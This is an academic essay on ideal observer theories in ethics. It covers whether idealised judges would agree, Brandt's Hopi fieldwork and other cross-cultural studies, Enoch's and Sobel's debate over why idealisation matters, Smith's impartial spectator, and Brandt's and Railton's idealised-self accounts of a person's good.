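Psychology did not settle whether such judges would agree. Harman quotes Brandt's remark, about a related question, that psychological theories gave no uniform answer. Gestalt psychology and Piaget's account of child development supported one answer, while Clark Hull's learning theory and psychoanalysis supported the other. The answer depends on what shapes people's attitudes. If attitudes mainly reflect how people understand a situation, people who understand it the same way should react the same way. But if attitudes mainly reflect what parents rewarded and punished, two people could understand a situation identically and still react differently.

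Jaśtal concludes that neither side has a decisive argument, because there is no way to test the theory. When people describe how an ideal observer would react, they are extrapolating from their own reactions. This is correct, but the stalemate weakens Firth's position more than Brandt's. Brandt claimed only that agreement is not guaranteed, and Firth's reply that nobody can prove disagreement doesn't refute that. Firth can still say that his analysis correctly defines moral words, since an analysis of what "right" means doesn't have to show that anything is right. But someone who wants to know whether the doctor may give the injection needs a reason to think the observers would agree about it.

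### What to say if they would not agree

Brandt himself responded by accepting relativism. In his discussion with Firth, he favoured a relativist version of the ideal observer theory, as Sturgeon (1994) notes in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*. Like Brandt's formula in *Hopi Ethics*, such a version has the drawback that people who think they are contradicting each other about the injection may both be right.

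Harman accepts relativism and tries to reduce this cost. He suggests that when relativists call an act wrong, they presuppose that their listeners share the morality they are speaking from, so two relativists who argue about cruelty to animals do mean to disagree. But if they find out that they have been relying on different moralities, they must either stop making these claims or misuse the words, which makes moral argument impossible between the people who disagree most deeply.

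Harman also restricts whom we can criticise. He argues that a moral demand applies to someone only if that person accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a mental defect such as confusion or illness. He believes some professional criminals have none of these faults and still see nothing wrong with killing for gain. If so, the demand not to kill does not apply to them, and he considers it a misuse of language to judge them by a morality they don't accept. On his view, we could lock up a hired killer but not say that it was wrong of him to kill.

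Harman's list of faults covers every condition except impartiality. A defender of all four conditions can say that the killer is not a qualified judge, because he gives his victim's life no weight. But as Gewirth's objection to Hare suggests, requiring impartiality is itself a moral commitment, and the killer doesn't share it.

Another response is that there is no moral truth about any question on which ideal observers would differ. Sturgeon asks why relativists do not prefer this view, and he found little more than passing attention to it in the literature. The view avoids saying that opposite judgments are both true. But it implies that the priest who condemns the injection and the campaigner who defends it are both wrong to think the question has a right answer, and the doctor still has to decide whether to give it.

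On Firth's analysis, "the injection is wrong" is false if even one observer would not disapprove of it. Most people would infer that the doctor may give the injection, so a single lenient observer could make almost anything permissible. To prevent this, a defender could say that the statement is true if all observers would disapprove, false if none would, and neither true nor false if only some would. This leaves the doctor without an answer when observers disagree, but that is at least less misleading than a permission that depends on one eccentric observer.

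Many philosophers have preferred to add conditions until the observers agree. Campbell adds benevolence, and Kawall suggests an observer with the virtues. Jaśtal gives three reasons to doubt that such additions could guarantee agreement. First, we have no complete theory of which traits affect moral reactions, so we don't know what to add. Second, some traits may have no single correct level, such as a person's appetite for risk, love of peace and quiet, or tendency to depression. Third, we have no neutral basis for deciding which levels disqualify an observer.

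The injection shows why the last of these is serious. Suppose the observers disagree because some of them fear death more than pain. We could make them agree by stipulating how much an ideal observer fears each, but we would then be deciding for ourselves how bad death is compared with suffering, which is a large part of what the doctor wanted to know.

Adding conditions can also make the observer less human. Brandt pointed out that an omniscient being could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious, so its emotional life would differ greatly from ours. If observers agree only because they no longer have recognisably human feelings, it is unclear why we should learn anything about how to live from their agreement. According to Sturgeon, Brandt later dropped many of the usual conditions in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), partly because he thought they assumed things that were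 in dispute.

A more cautious defender could claim only that ideal observers would agree on some questions. They might all condemn torturing a child for fun even if they would disagree about the injection. Rawls relied on something similar in 1951 when he counted only those judgments on which competent judges agree, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's idealised wishes only where those wishes cohere. This is the most plausible of the responses, but it makes the theory least useful where people most need help, because the questions that divide real people are the most likely to divide ideal observers. It also still needs a contested account of a sound mind, since an observer who enjoyed the child's pain would prevent agreement unless the theory excluded him as not "normal".

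The defender would also need a way to tell which questions judges who meet the conditions would agree on. Present agreement is a poor guide, since for centuries many educated people who had thought about slavery saw nothing wrong with it.

All these responses assume that what is right depends on how ideal judges would react. Someone who denies this can say that there is one correct answer about the injection but flawless judges might still disagree about it. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a related position called divergentism. It holds that people who think moral judgments can be true or false may reject relativism and still accept that some moral disagreements are deep, meaning they do not result from anyone's mistake. Firth could not say this about ideal observers, because on his analysis there is nothing beyond their reactions for them to get wrong.

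### Brandt among the Hopi

Brandt had looked for evidence about convergence before he wrote to Firth. Anthropologists such as Edward Westermarck had described peoples with very different moral codes, but Brandt saw that their reports rarely showed whether these peoples would still disagree if they held the same factual beliefs. For example, a people might kill their parents before old age because they believe that everyone enters the next life with the body they had at death. They may care about their parents as much as anyone else does and differ only in what they believe about the afterlife.

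To find out, Brandt lived for a time among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and published the results in *Hopi Ethics*. He asked people what they thought was right and wrong and what beliefs lay behind their answers. Some found the questions hard and were amazed at the suggestion that an ethical question might have no right answer.

The best-known difference Brandt found concerns animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One person he interviewed told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*). Brandt expected many white Americans to object.

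He then tried to trace the difference to a disagreement about non-moral facts. If the Hopi had thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals that suffer in this life are rewarded in the next, their tolerance would have been easy to explain. But the people he interviewed believed neither, and he could find no other factual belief that explained it. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude" and that groups sometimes judge the same thing differently even when their beliefs about it are identical.

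The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that little of philosophical importance follows from this. She draws on the idea of situational meaning from Gestalt psychology, which holds that practices, remarks and institutions have meanings peculiar to their culture. An outsider who sees a child tormenting a bird may misunderstand what the child and the adults are doing. If so, the Hopi and the white Americans are not making opposite judgments about the same thing. Moody-Adams thinks this difficulty is "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found a moral disagreement between cultures that no argument could resolve.

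Philosophers who expect ideal judges to agree explain such disagreements by some fault in the people who disagree or in their circumstances. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) call this a "defusing explanation" and are sceptical that it always works. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris and his co-authors defend Brandt's method against Moody-Adams. They reply that careful observation and interviews can support confident conclusions about what people in another culture value. They add that if she were right, nobody could cite evidence from other cultures to show either that people fundamentally disagree or that they fundamentally agree.

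This is a good answer to Moody-Adams, but Brandt's case doesn't show that fully qualified judges would disagree. Someone can believe that a bird feels pain without picturing what it feels, and several versions of the conditions, including Brandt's own, require the judge to have the facts vividly in mind. The adults may also tolerate what the children do without thinking it right. And if impartiality requires giving an animal's pain the same weight as an equal human pain, the Hopi attitude may fail that condition, and so may the attitude of an American who pities the bird but eats chickens raised in crowded sheds. The case is still good evidence that agreement about the facts is not enough for moral agreement.

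Another way to explain away such disputes is to say that people on both sides share the same moral values. C. D. Meyers defended this idea in 2013, and *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects it. The idea would be hard to apply to the Hopi, unless they disapprove of animal suffering as much as their critics do but think something else outweighs it in this case.

### Insults, omissions and intentions

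Doris and his co-authors give a more recent example. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) argue that white southerners in the United States still have a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, if necessary with violence. In one study, they sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, the applicant had killed a man who boasted in a bar about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and then challenged him to fight. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but no more sympathetic to the thief.

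In a laboratory study, an actor bumped into white male students in a corridor and called each one an "asshole". Insulted southerners showed much larger rises in cortisol, a stress hormone, and in testosterone than insulted northerners.

Doris and his co-authors argue that full information and impartiality would not remove this disagreement. Northerners and southerners would presumably agree on what happened in the bar. Southerners also don't seem to be making an exception for themselves, since the employers sympathized with a stranger from Michigan. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about what an insult justifies.

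The argument about impartiality is weaker than it looks, because Doris and his co-authors understand impartiality roughly as a willingness to universalise one's judgments. If a judge also had to give equal weight to equal interests, he would have to compare one man's honour with another man's life, and it is hard to see how honour could outweigh life. The southerner might answer that honour is worth more than life to every man, including the one who died. But information might correct that claim, since it is about how much honour matters to people.

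Southerners' attitudes might also change if they learned where those attitudes came from. Nisbett and Cohen trace the culture of honour to herders from remote parts of Britain, whose animals were easy to steal and who could not rely on the state to protect them, so a reputation for answering insults was useful to them. A southerner who learned that his feelings about insults came from conditions that have largely disappeared might trust those feelings less, or he might value his honour regardless of its origins.

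Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) accept that the southern data show the two groups disapproving of violence after an insult to different degrees, but they deny that this is a real moral disagreement. They think a study of Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, is better evidence of one. In that study, Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayans did not judge a harmful action worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users judged the action substantially worse.

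H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western communities, one urban and one rural. Whether someone had acted intentionally made a large difference to people's moral judgments in some of these places, including both Western ones, but little or no difference in others. Such disagreements are harder to resolve by adding facts, because both sides may know that a harm was accidental and still differ over how much that matters. However, the researchers studied ordinary people who had done nothing to meet the conditions, and some of them might change their minds after hearing the other side's reasons.

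### People who meet some of the conditions

Kawall suggests we can make progress in a moral dispute by giving everyone as much of the same information as possible and correcting for their biases. James Fishkin's deliberative polls come close to trying this. The organisers select a cross-section of the public, send them briefing papers with arguments on each side, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. Participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after.

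For a poll called America in One Room, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

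This is a large change for a few days of discussion. It suggests that some political disagreement, including on strongly moral questions, depends on ignorance of the facts or of what other people think. But the participants still disagreed. Even on immigration, two in five of the Republicans kept a view that most Democrats rejected. We also cannot be sure that information caused the change, because people become more accommodating when they spend a weekend in friendly conversation with their opponents.

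Christian List, Fishkin and others (2013) found in a study of earlier deliberative polls that discussion can help people agree on what their dispute is about. After deliberating, more participants ranked the options along a single scale, such as from less to more public spending, although they still preferred different points on it. Ideal observers might likewise understand their dispute perfectly without resolving it.

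Another way to test this is to study professional philosophers, who have more practice than most people in drawing careful inferences and treating like cases alike. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles in different orders to more than 300 philosophers, a larger group of other academics, and an even larger group of people outside universities. One pair of puzzles contrasted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley with turning the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person. People who judge the pushing case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly.

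The order should not matter to a good judge, because it adds no information about either case. Yet it affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other two groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Some philosophers apparently adjusted their principles to fit verdicts that the order had influenced.

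Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effect of order in a second study, published in 2015. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

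These results count against the idea that ordinary philosophical training brings people close to sound inference. It is less clear what they imply about whether ideal judges would agree. A critic can point out that two philosophers with the same information and training may disagree because they met two examples in a different order. A defender can answer that the order of the examples would not distort an ideal judge's reasoning. If even experts make such mistakes, we should expect a good deal of moral disagreement whether or not ideal judges would agree.

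None of this research tested judges who met all four conditions. The voters in Texas had briefing papers, whereas Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact. The philosophers had training in argument, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask them to imagine each victim's life vividly, and did not check whether they were tired. We also can't predict the effect of full information by extending a trend from partial information. Two voters who agree after reading a briefing might disagree again if they knew more, for instance because the briefing left out a fact that matters greatly to one of them and not at all to the other.

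Researchers also could not easily recognise success. If their best-qualified judges disagreed, Firth could say, as he did in 1955, that one of them must have missed something, and if they agreed, Brandt could say that they all had the same kind of upbringing. In a fairer experiment, researchers would choose judges from societies as different as those Barrett and his colleagues studied, and would decide what counts as being informed, impartial and of sound mind before seeing anyone's verdict. If the judges still disagreed, that would not prove that ideal observers would differ, but Firth's supporters would have to name the overlooked fact or the failing that they thought was responsible.

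## Why should the verdict of an idealised judge count?

Even if every judge who met the four conditions agreed that an eviction was wrong, the landlord could ask why that should matter to him, since the judges are imaginary and he is not one of them. A good answer has to explain how their disapproval is connected to the wrongness of the eviction.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The same question arises about an ideal observer. On the constitutive reading, the observer's approval is what makes an act right. On the evidential reading, the act is right for some other reason, and the observer's approval is a reliable sign that it is.

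The evidential reading leaves open what rightness is, and its defenders must also explain how the observer recognises rightness from non-moral facts alone. An art expert can identify a Vermeer from its pigments because she has studied other paintings known to be his, but nobody has a collection of acts whose rightness was established without moral judgment.

The constitutive reading explains what rightness is, but it seems to give the wrong reason why acts are right or wrong. The first commenter on the blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) suggests that we should think something wrong because of the reasons our idealised selves would have for disapproving of it, not merely because they would disapprove. If the observer disapproves of the eviction because a child will spend a freezing night in a car, the child's suffering seems enough to make the eviction wrong.

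A defender can reply that the observer's disapproval explains why the suffering counts against the eviction and the colour of the car does not, and is not an extra reason itself. This answers the complaint about reasons, but it still implies that the suffering would not have counted if ideal observers had been indifferent to it. The defender can rule out such indifference only by building sympathy or benevolence into the observer, which is itself a moral choice.

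### Enoch's watch

Suppose the housing officer approves an eviction because an inspector has reported that the tenant lets her flat to tourists. He then learns that the inspector went to the wrong building, so he withdraws his approval. Almost everyone would trust his second verdict more than his first. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that people who accept the constitutive reading have trouble explaining why.

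Enoch compares the judge to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time does not depend on the watch and a watch in good condition is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, then, as Enoch writes in a passage that Sobel (2009) quotes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". A flat battery could not make the watch wrong, so this reason for charging it would disappear.

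On the evidential reading, whether the eviction is right does not depend on the officer's verdict, and a true report makes him more likely to judge it correctly. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent fact about rightness for his verdict to match, so a defender of this reading needs some other reason to give authority to informed approval and none to the officer's first reaction.

One possible reason is that idealised theories give more believable results. Nobody thinks that an eviction becomes right because a misinformed official approves of it. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised theories give the right result in every case. But he points out that many theories could be built to give the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

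Enoch also thinks that the usual reasons for basing value on attitudes favour people's actual attitudes. Railton, for example, wants a person's good to be something that engages that person. Enoch takes this to mean the person as he is now, not a better-informed version of him. Enoch suspects that philosophers start from actual attitudes, find that these give absurd results, and idealise only to avoid them.

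### What a desire is really for

Sobel replies on behalf of subjectivists about well-being, who hold that something is good for a person because she wants it in the right way. Most of them appeal to idealised desires, because a woman who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, although she would love it and be better off for eating it.

Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will choose or having any view about which she ought to like. The improvements do aim at an independent fact, as Enoch's watch example requires, but it is a fact about what each flavour tastes like to her, not about value.

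Sobel holds that informed desires should count because a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, not for the option itself. A defender of the constitutive reading can use this to explain the officer's change of mind. He first approved of evicting a tenant who had let her flat to tourists, which this tenant had not done. Once he knows the truth, he is reacting to the eviction that would actually take place.

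Sobel also doubts that anyone chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. If they are right, full information would be a strange choice for someone seeking particular answers. He also doesn't accept that actual desires have more authority. Visitors who ask local people where to eat don't regard the preferences they would form with local knowledge as alien to them. Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the challenge stands.

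Sobel's argument works for the constitutive reading, but it supports only some of the four conditions. It explains why a judge should know the facts and picture them accurately, but not why he should be impartial or sane. An officer who spares his cousin may know exactly what eviction would be like for her and what her arrears cost the landlord, so his preference is as much about the real case as an impartial officer's would be. The judge who ignores pain on Tuesdays may likewise have an accurate picture of the pain he ignores. Sobel was writing about what is good for one person and did not need to justify impartiality or sanity in a judge, but a theory of moral judgment needs a further argument for them.

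Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the very different roles it can play. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, Enoch is mistaken to treat idealisation as a repair, but subjectivists also can't assume that full information is the improvement they need.

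Sobel's article discusses two roles that information can play. It can help a person get what he already wants, as when a man who wants gin learns that the bottle contains petrol. It can also change what he wants for its own sake. If the officer wanted all along to evict only tenants who broke the rules, the corrected report may just help him do that. Picturing the child in the car might change what he wants for its own sake.

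The philosopher Donald Hubin gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake, so on his view they need information only to work out how to get it. Enoch answers that Hubin still has to explain why those desires count and others do not. Hubin's approach would also not help much with moral judgment, because an officer who enjoyed making people homeless would only learn from the information how to do it more efficiently.

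### Does ordinary moral talk support idealisation?

People withdraw moral judgments when they discover that they were ignorant or biased. David Lewis suggested that this practice supports idealisation. Ben-Moshe reports Enoch's example of someone who calls lifelong solitude valuable but turns out to have little idea of what such a life involves. We then stop treating him as a competent judge of the matter.

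Enoch agrees that people do this, but thinks it supports the evidential reading. When the officer learns about the wrong building, he is likely to say "I was wrong", as he would about a date or a distance. Enoch holds that the best explanation of such behaviour is that people believe in independent facts about value and think that informed judges are better at detecting them. This belief may be false, but as long as it explains the practice, the practice can't support a theory that denies such facts.

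The blog post shows that a constitutive theory can also make sense of "I was wrong". If an act is wrong for me because my idealised self would disapprove of it, I can easily be mistaken about what that self would think, and I can learn from the mistake. Ben-Moshe adds that a theory based on an imagined spectator's approval meets two key requirements of ordinary moral talk. What is right must not depend on what any actual person or group approves of, and it must make sense to say that everyone is wrong and perhaps always has been. Enoch thinks ordinary moral talk also requires independent moral facts, and Ben-Moshe does not try to settle whether it does.

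The constitutive reading therefore allows for moral error, even error that everyone shares. But people who believe in independent moral facts can explain the officer's retraction at least as easily, so the practice gives only them a reason to idealise.

Ben-Moshe offers a further argument for the constitutive reading. Our first assessments of conduct consist in approving or disapproving of it. We discover that real onlookers are sometimes ignorant or have a stake in the matter, so we imagine one who is informed and has no stake. Since our first assessments consisted in approval or disapproval, he thinks it is reasonable to suppose that what is actually right consists in the imagined onlooker's approval.

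That last step is doubtful. People first judge temperature by feeling hot or cold, and they learn to distrust the feeling when they have a fever. It doesn't follow that temperature consists in what a healthy person would feel. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have refuted the belief in independent moral facts. He is writing mainly for people who already doubt that there are any, and the argument is more persuasive to them because they have rejected the most obvious alternative.

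Enoch makes one exception to his argument, for philosophers who admit that ordinary moral thought assumes independent facts and propose to replace it with something more defensible. They can drop that assumption and keep the useful parts of the practice, including the habit of correcting for ignorance. Sobel points out that this exception covers many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt and Railton. But if the landlord asks whether the eviction is wrong in the ordinary sense, these philosophers will answer a slightly different question, and they must explain why he should care about that one instead.

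### Idealising to solve practical problems

Colour suggests another way to defend the constitutive reading. Many philosophers think that a coat is red because of how it looks to people. Yet shoppers take a coat to the window to check its colour and ignore how it looks under an orange street lamp. If those philosophers are right, a property can depend on people's responses even though responses in some conditions count for more. One practical reason to prefer daylight is that people can tell more colours apart in it and agree about them more often.

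Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, gives a similar explanation for moral judgment, which he traces to Hume and Smith. He considers Sobel's reply only partial. On his account, people run into practical problems when they act on their uncorrected attitudes, and they solve these problems by learning to discount some reactions and rely on others. In doing this, they treat a certain point of view as the best for this purpose, without having to assume that it detects independent truths.

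Different problems call for different points of view. In one of Kauppinen's examples, a pop star dresses brilliantly and treats her assistants badly. An ideal critic would admire her for her style, but an impartial spectator would not admire her morally.

Kauppinen's explanation covers impartiality, which Sobel's does not. If landlords call whatever helps landlords right, and tenants do the same for tenants, the word can't help settle their disputes. They need a point of view that both can take up. It also must not rely on false reports, because an officer who acted on every rumour would soon anger the whole building. His explanation therefore gives defenders of the constitutive reading a reason to correct the officer's verdict without appealing to an independent fact about the eviction.

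The difficulty is deciding whose problems count. A group of slaveholders who judged one another fairly could have settled most of their quarrels about debts and boundaries while ignoring the people they enslaved. We can object that they left the worst problem unsolved, but only if we already think that the slaves' troubles matter as much as their owners'. The need to settle disputes explains why people who must deal with each other would want an impartial judge, but not why they should be impartial towards people they can safely ignore.

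### Why would anyone care what an imagined judge feels?

A landlord who accepts all of this may still be unmoved. On the evidential reading, he will care what the observer thinks if he cares about doing what is right, just as he cares what a good watch shows because he cares what time it is. Every theory of morality faces the question of why he should care about doing what is right.

The constitutive reading has another problem. If an act's rightness consists in the fact that the observer would approve of it, then someone who tries to do the right thing seems to be seeking approval. Nick Zangwill objects that people sometimes do things simply because they are right. Kawall responds to this objection in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004). According to Ben-Moshe, Kawall answers that there are different kinds of approval, and that it matters whose approval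 a person seeks.

Ben-Moshe bases a different answer on Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. Suppose the officer's manager praises him for evicting the tenant promptly. Once the officer learns that the report was false, the praise will probably make him uncomfortable, even if the manager never finds out.

Ben-Moshe describes how such a desire might develop in a child. A boy enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until it bothers him that his brother drew it. Later he may be dissatisfied even when she praises his own drawings, because his mother would praise them anyway. He starts to want the opinion of someone who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. Smith's impartial spectator is an imagined person of this kind. Someone who believes the spectator would approve of what he has done can be content even if nobody around him approves.

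This is a plausible account of how a person could care about an imagined judge without merely wanting to be liked. It might seem circular, since an act is worthy of approval only if the spectator would approve of it, but Ben-Moshe replies that the desire and the standard develop together. At first the boy wants praise only for what he has really done, and does not yet want the approval of an impartial spectator.

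Ben-Moshe acknowledges that he has no studies to show that most people have this desire. He is also less convincing about people who lack it entirely. He suggests that we might not call them distinctively human, and that we would not know how to make sense of applying moral standards to them. Harman reached a similar conclusion about the hired killer. The conclusion is just as uncomfortable here, because a person who doesn't care whether he deserves approval may be the one we most want to criticise.

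### A spectator built from real onlookers

Someone who wants to deserve approval could still share his neighbours' prejudices. A slaveholder might want to deserve the approval of a well-informed, fair-minded slaveholder. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes two spectators. A *societal* spectator knows the facts and applies the standards of a particular society without favouritism. A *universal* spectator considers the interests and perspectives of everyone affected, whether or not the society thinks they count.

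The universal spectator leaves some local standards in place. Smith observed that manners the Russians thought highly polite would have seemed rude at the French court, and that what counted as thrift in a Polish nobleman would have looked like extravagance in Amsterdam. Ben-Moshe allows such differences but uses the universal spectator to limit them, so that no local custom can justify slavery or genocide.

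He thinks people can get from the first spectator to the second through ordinary experience. Someone learns more about a despised group and imagines himself in their situation, and his conscience begins to take their interests into account. This helps him imagine what the situation is like for *them*, with their own fears and attachments, and he comes to see their interests as equal to his own.

His example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton told people who claimed that African parents commonly sold their children that he had never heard of a case. He also asked readers to imagine men who had never seen the sea being forced onto a ship by strangers and fearing that they would be eaten.

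Newton's essay shows how true information and sympathy can work together against prejudice. It is weaker evidence of what changed his own mind because, as Ben-Moshe grants, Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change. One man's history also can't show that most slaveholders could have made the same change.

Ben-Moshe needs that stronger claim. He argues that the universal spectator has authority over slaveholders and Nazis because most of them *could* have reached its standpoint, and that their choice not to doesn't remove this authority. They had enough imagination and sympathy, and to some extent they wanted to deserve approval, so they could have reasoned from that desire to the conclusion that the spectator's verdict applied to them.

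Ben-Moshe accepts that his theory assumes a connection between morality and impartiality, but he says it doesn't assume from the start that everyone counts. Even slaveholders thought that disputes between slaveholders should be judged impartially. This limited assumption is easier to accept, but a slaveholder who was fair only to other slaveholders would not have contradicted himself. Ben-Moshe describes how many people could come to give up that position, but he doesn't show that reason requires anyone to do so.

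We also need to explain why the spectator is a good standard. His own approval can't show this, because he would trivially approve of his own pattern of approval. If we bring in a second spectator to assess the first, we have to explain why the second one's approval doesn't settle what is right. Ben-Moshe proposes that actual people make this assessment by asking whether they can recognise the spectator as the best version of their own ethical selves.

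He thinks that Smith's spectator passes this test and Firth's observer fails it. Most people can become better informed and more sympathetic, but nobody can recognise himself in a being who knows everything. It is also unclear whether such a being's approval would satisfy a desire that grew out of living with other people. On the constitutive reading, this is a good reason to prefer the modest judge, because a standard made from human responses should be one that people can care about. On the evidential reading it is a weaker reason, because a judge's verdict can be reliable evidence even if we don't recognise ourselves in the judge.

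The test may also favour a judge who is not idealised enough. An eighteenth-century slaveholder would probably have found it easier to recognise his best self in a fair-minded slaveholder than in a spectator who condemned his way of life. Ben-Moshe can reply that the test concerns what the slaveholder could have recognised after learning more about the people he owned and imagining their lives. But then the slaveholder has to improve his judgment before his opinion of the standard counts, and Enoch can ask again why the improved opinion should have more authority than his original one.

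## How did the idealised judge become an idealised version of oneself?

The landlord may dismiss an imaginary judge's verdict, but he would probably hesitate if he learned that he himself would drop his plan once he understood it better. Several philosophers have therefore replaced the impartial judge with an improved version of the person who has to choose. Firth asked what any ideal observer would approve of, whereas the newer theories mostly ask what a particular person would want for herself if she knew more. What she would want for herself is what is good for her, which may not be what is right.

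This second question is older than Firth's. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. It is attractive because people often want things that will disappoint them. Sobel mentions a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says he would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Information can correct such desires without applying a stranger's standard. According to Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind this approach is that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

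The change of question removes impartiality. Harsanyi's 1982 definition of what a person rationally wants keeps the other three conditions almost exactly. A person rationally wants what he would prefer if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. A landlord could meet all three conditions and still want to evict his tenant. Knowing more about her might make him pity her, or it might only help him time the eviction for a week when she will be too ill to contest it. This result is compatible with a theory of one person's good, but such a theory does not answer the tenant's complaint.

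To see how the theories work for one person, suppose Clara, who is nineteen, can train as either a hospice nurse or a concert pianist. Nursing would teach her to notice fear in a stranger's face and to care deeply whether someone dies in peace, but she would become less sensitive to music, until one good recording sounded much like another. As a pianist, she would hear things in Schubert that she can't hear now, but to practise eight hours a day she would have to stop noticing when people around her need something. She wants to know which life would be better for her.

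### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt turned to questions like Clara's in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). *Wide Reflective Equilibrium Theory and Moral Justification* (Haji, 1983) describes how he replaces an ethical question with one that uses non-moral language and that people can answer by observation, science or some other familiar kind of reasoning. He refuses to rely on moral convictions or on intuitions about what words mean. He asks whether the desire for something would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, instead of asking whether it is a good thing to want.

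Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive a process in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect the desire. Nobody argues with her or praises her for the right answer. Brandt thought that people acquire many of their desires and aversions through conditioning, and that repeated exposure to the facts could undo some of it. For example, a man who dislikes all dogs because one bit him as a child may lose the dislike if he keeps reminding himself how rarely dogs bite.

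*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who asks himself whether, after cognitive psychotherapy, he would prefer the new post. Clara could ask the same about becoming a pianist. If she wants to be one only because her parents sneered at nurses, the wish may fade once she has pictured a nurse's working day often enough.

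Another worry is that Brandt's test measures how deeply a desire is rooted rather than whether it rests on a mistake. Clara's parents may have taught her their contempt for nurses so early that no exposure to the facts will change it. The test would then count a wish based on that contempt as rational.

### Railton's advisor

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless means-end reasoning. He calls this improved person A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their situations differ. For example, A may badly need more information, but A+ has no use for it. Philosophers call such an improved self an ideal advisor.

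Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids. He would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him. These facts also explain Lonnie-Plus's wish, which does not itself make the liquids good. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might put the chance of some event at one in five, but the physics sets that chance, whatever anyone thinks. This gives Railton a partial answer to Enoch, because the advisor now indicates an independent fact, as a watch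 indicates the time. Such facts can also explain what happens to people. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids, drinks them and recovers, even if he chose them by luck.

Clara's case is harder than Lonnie's. Lonnie already wants to feel better, so he only needs to learn how. The facts about Clara may determine what each life would be like for her, but it is less clear that they determine which life would be better.

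Railton brings impartiality back when he turns from a person's good to morality. He suggests that an act is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. He admits that some people may be made in such a way that cruel or otherwise unattractive things are good for them, in which case we should object that these things are morally bad. He also accepts that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right. The landlord can therefore take his own advisor seriously and still ask why the impartial standard should matter to him.

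### Lewis and Smith

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them but doesn't value them. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Clara would have to imagine both lives as thoroughly as she could, then notice which she wanted to want.

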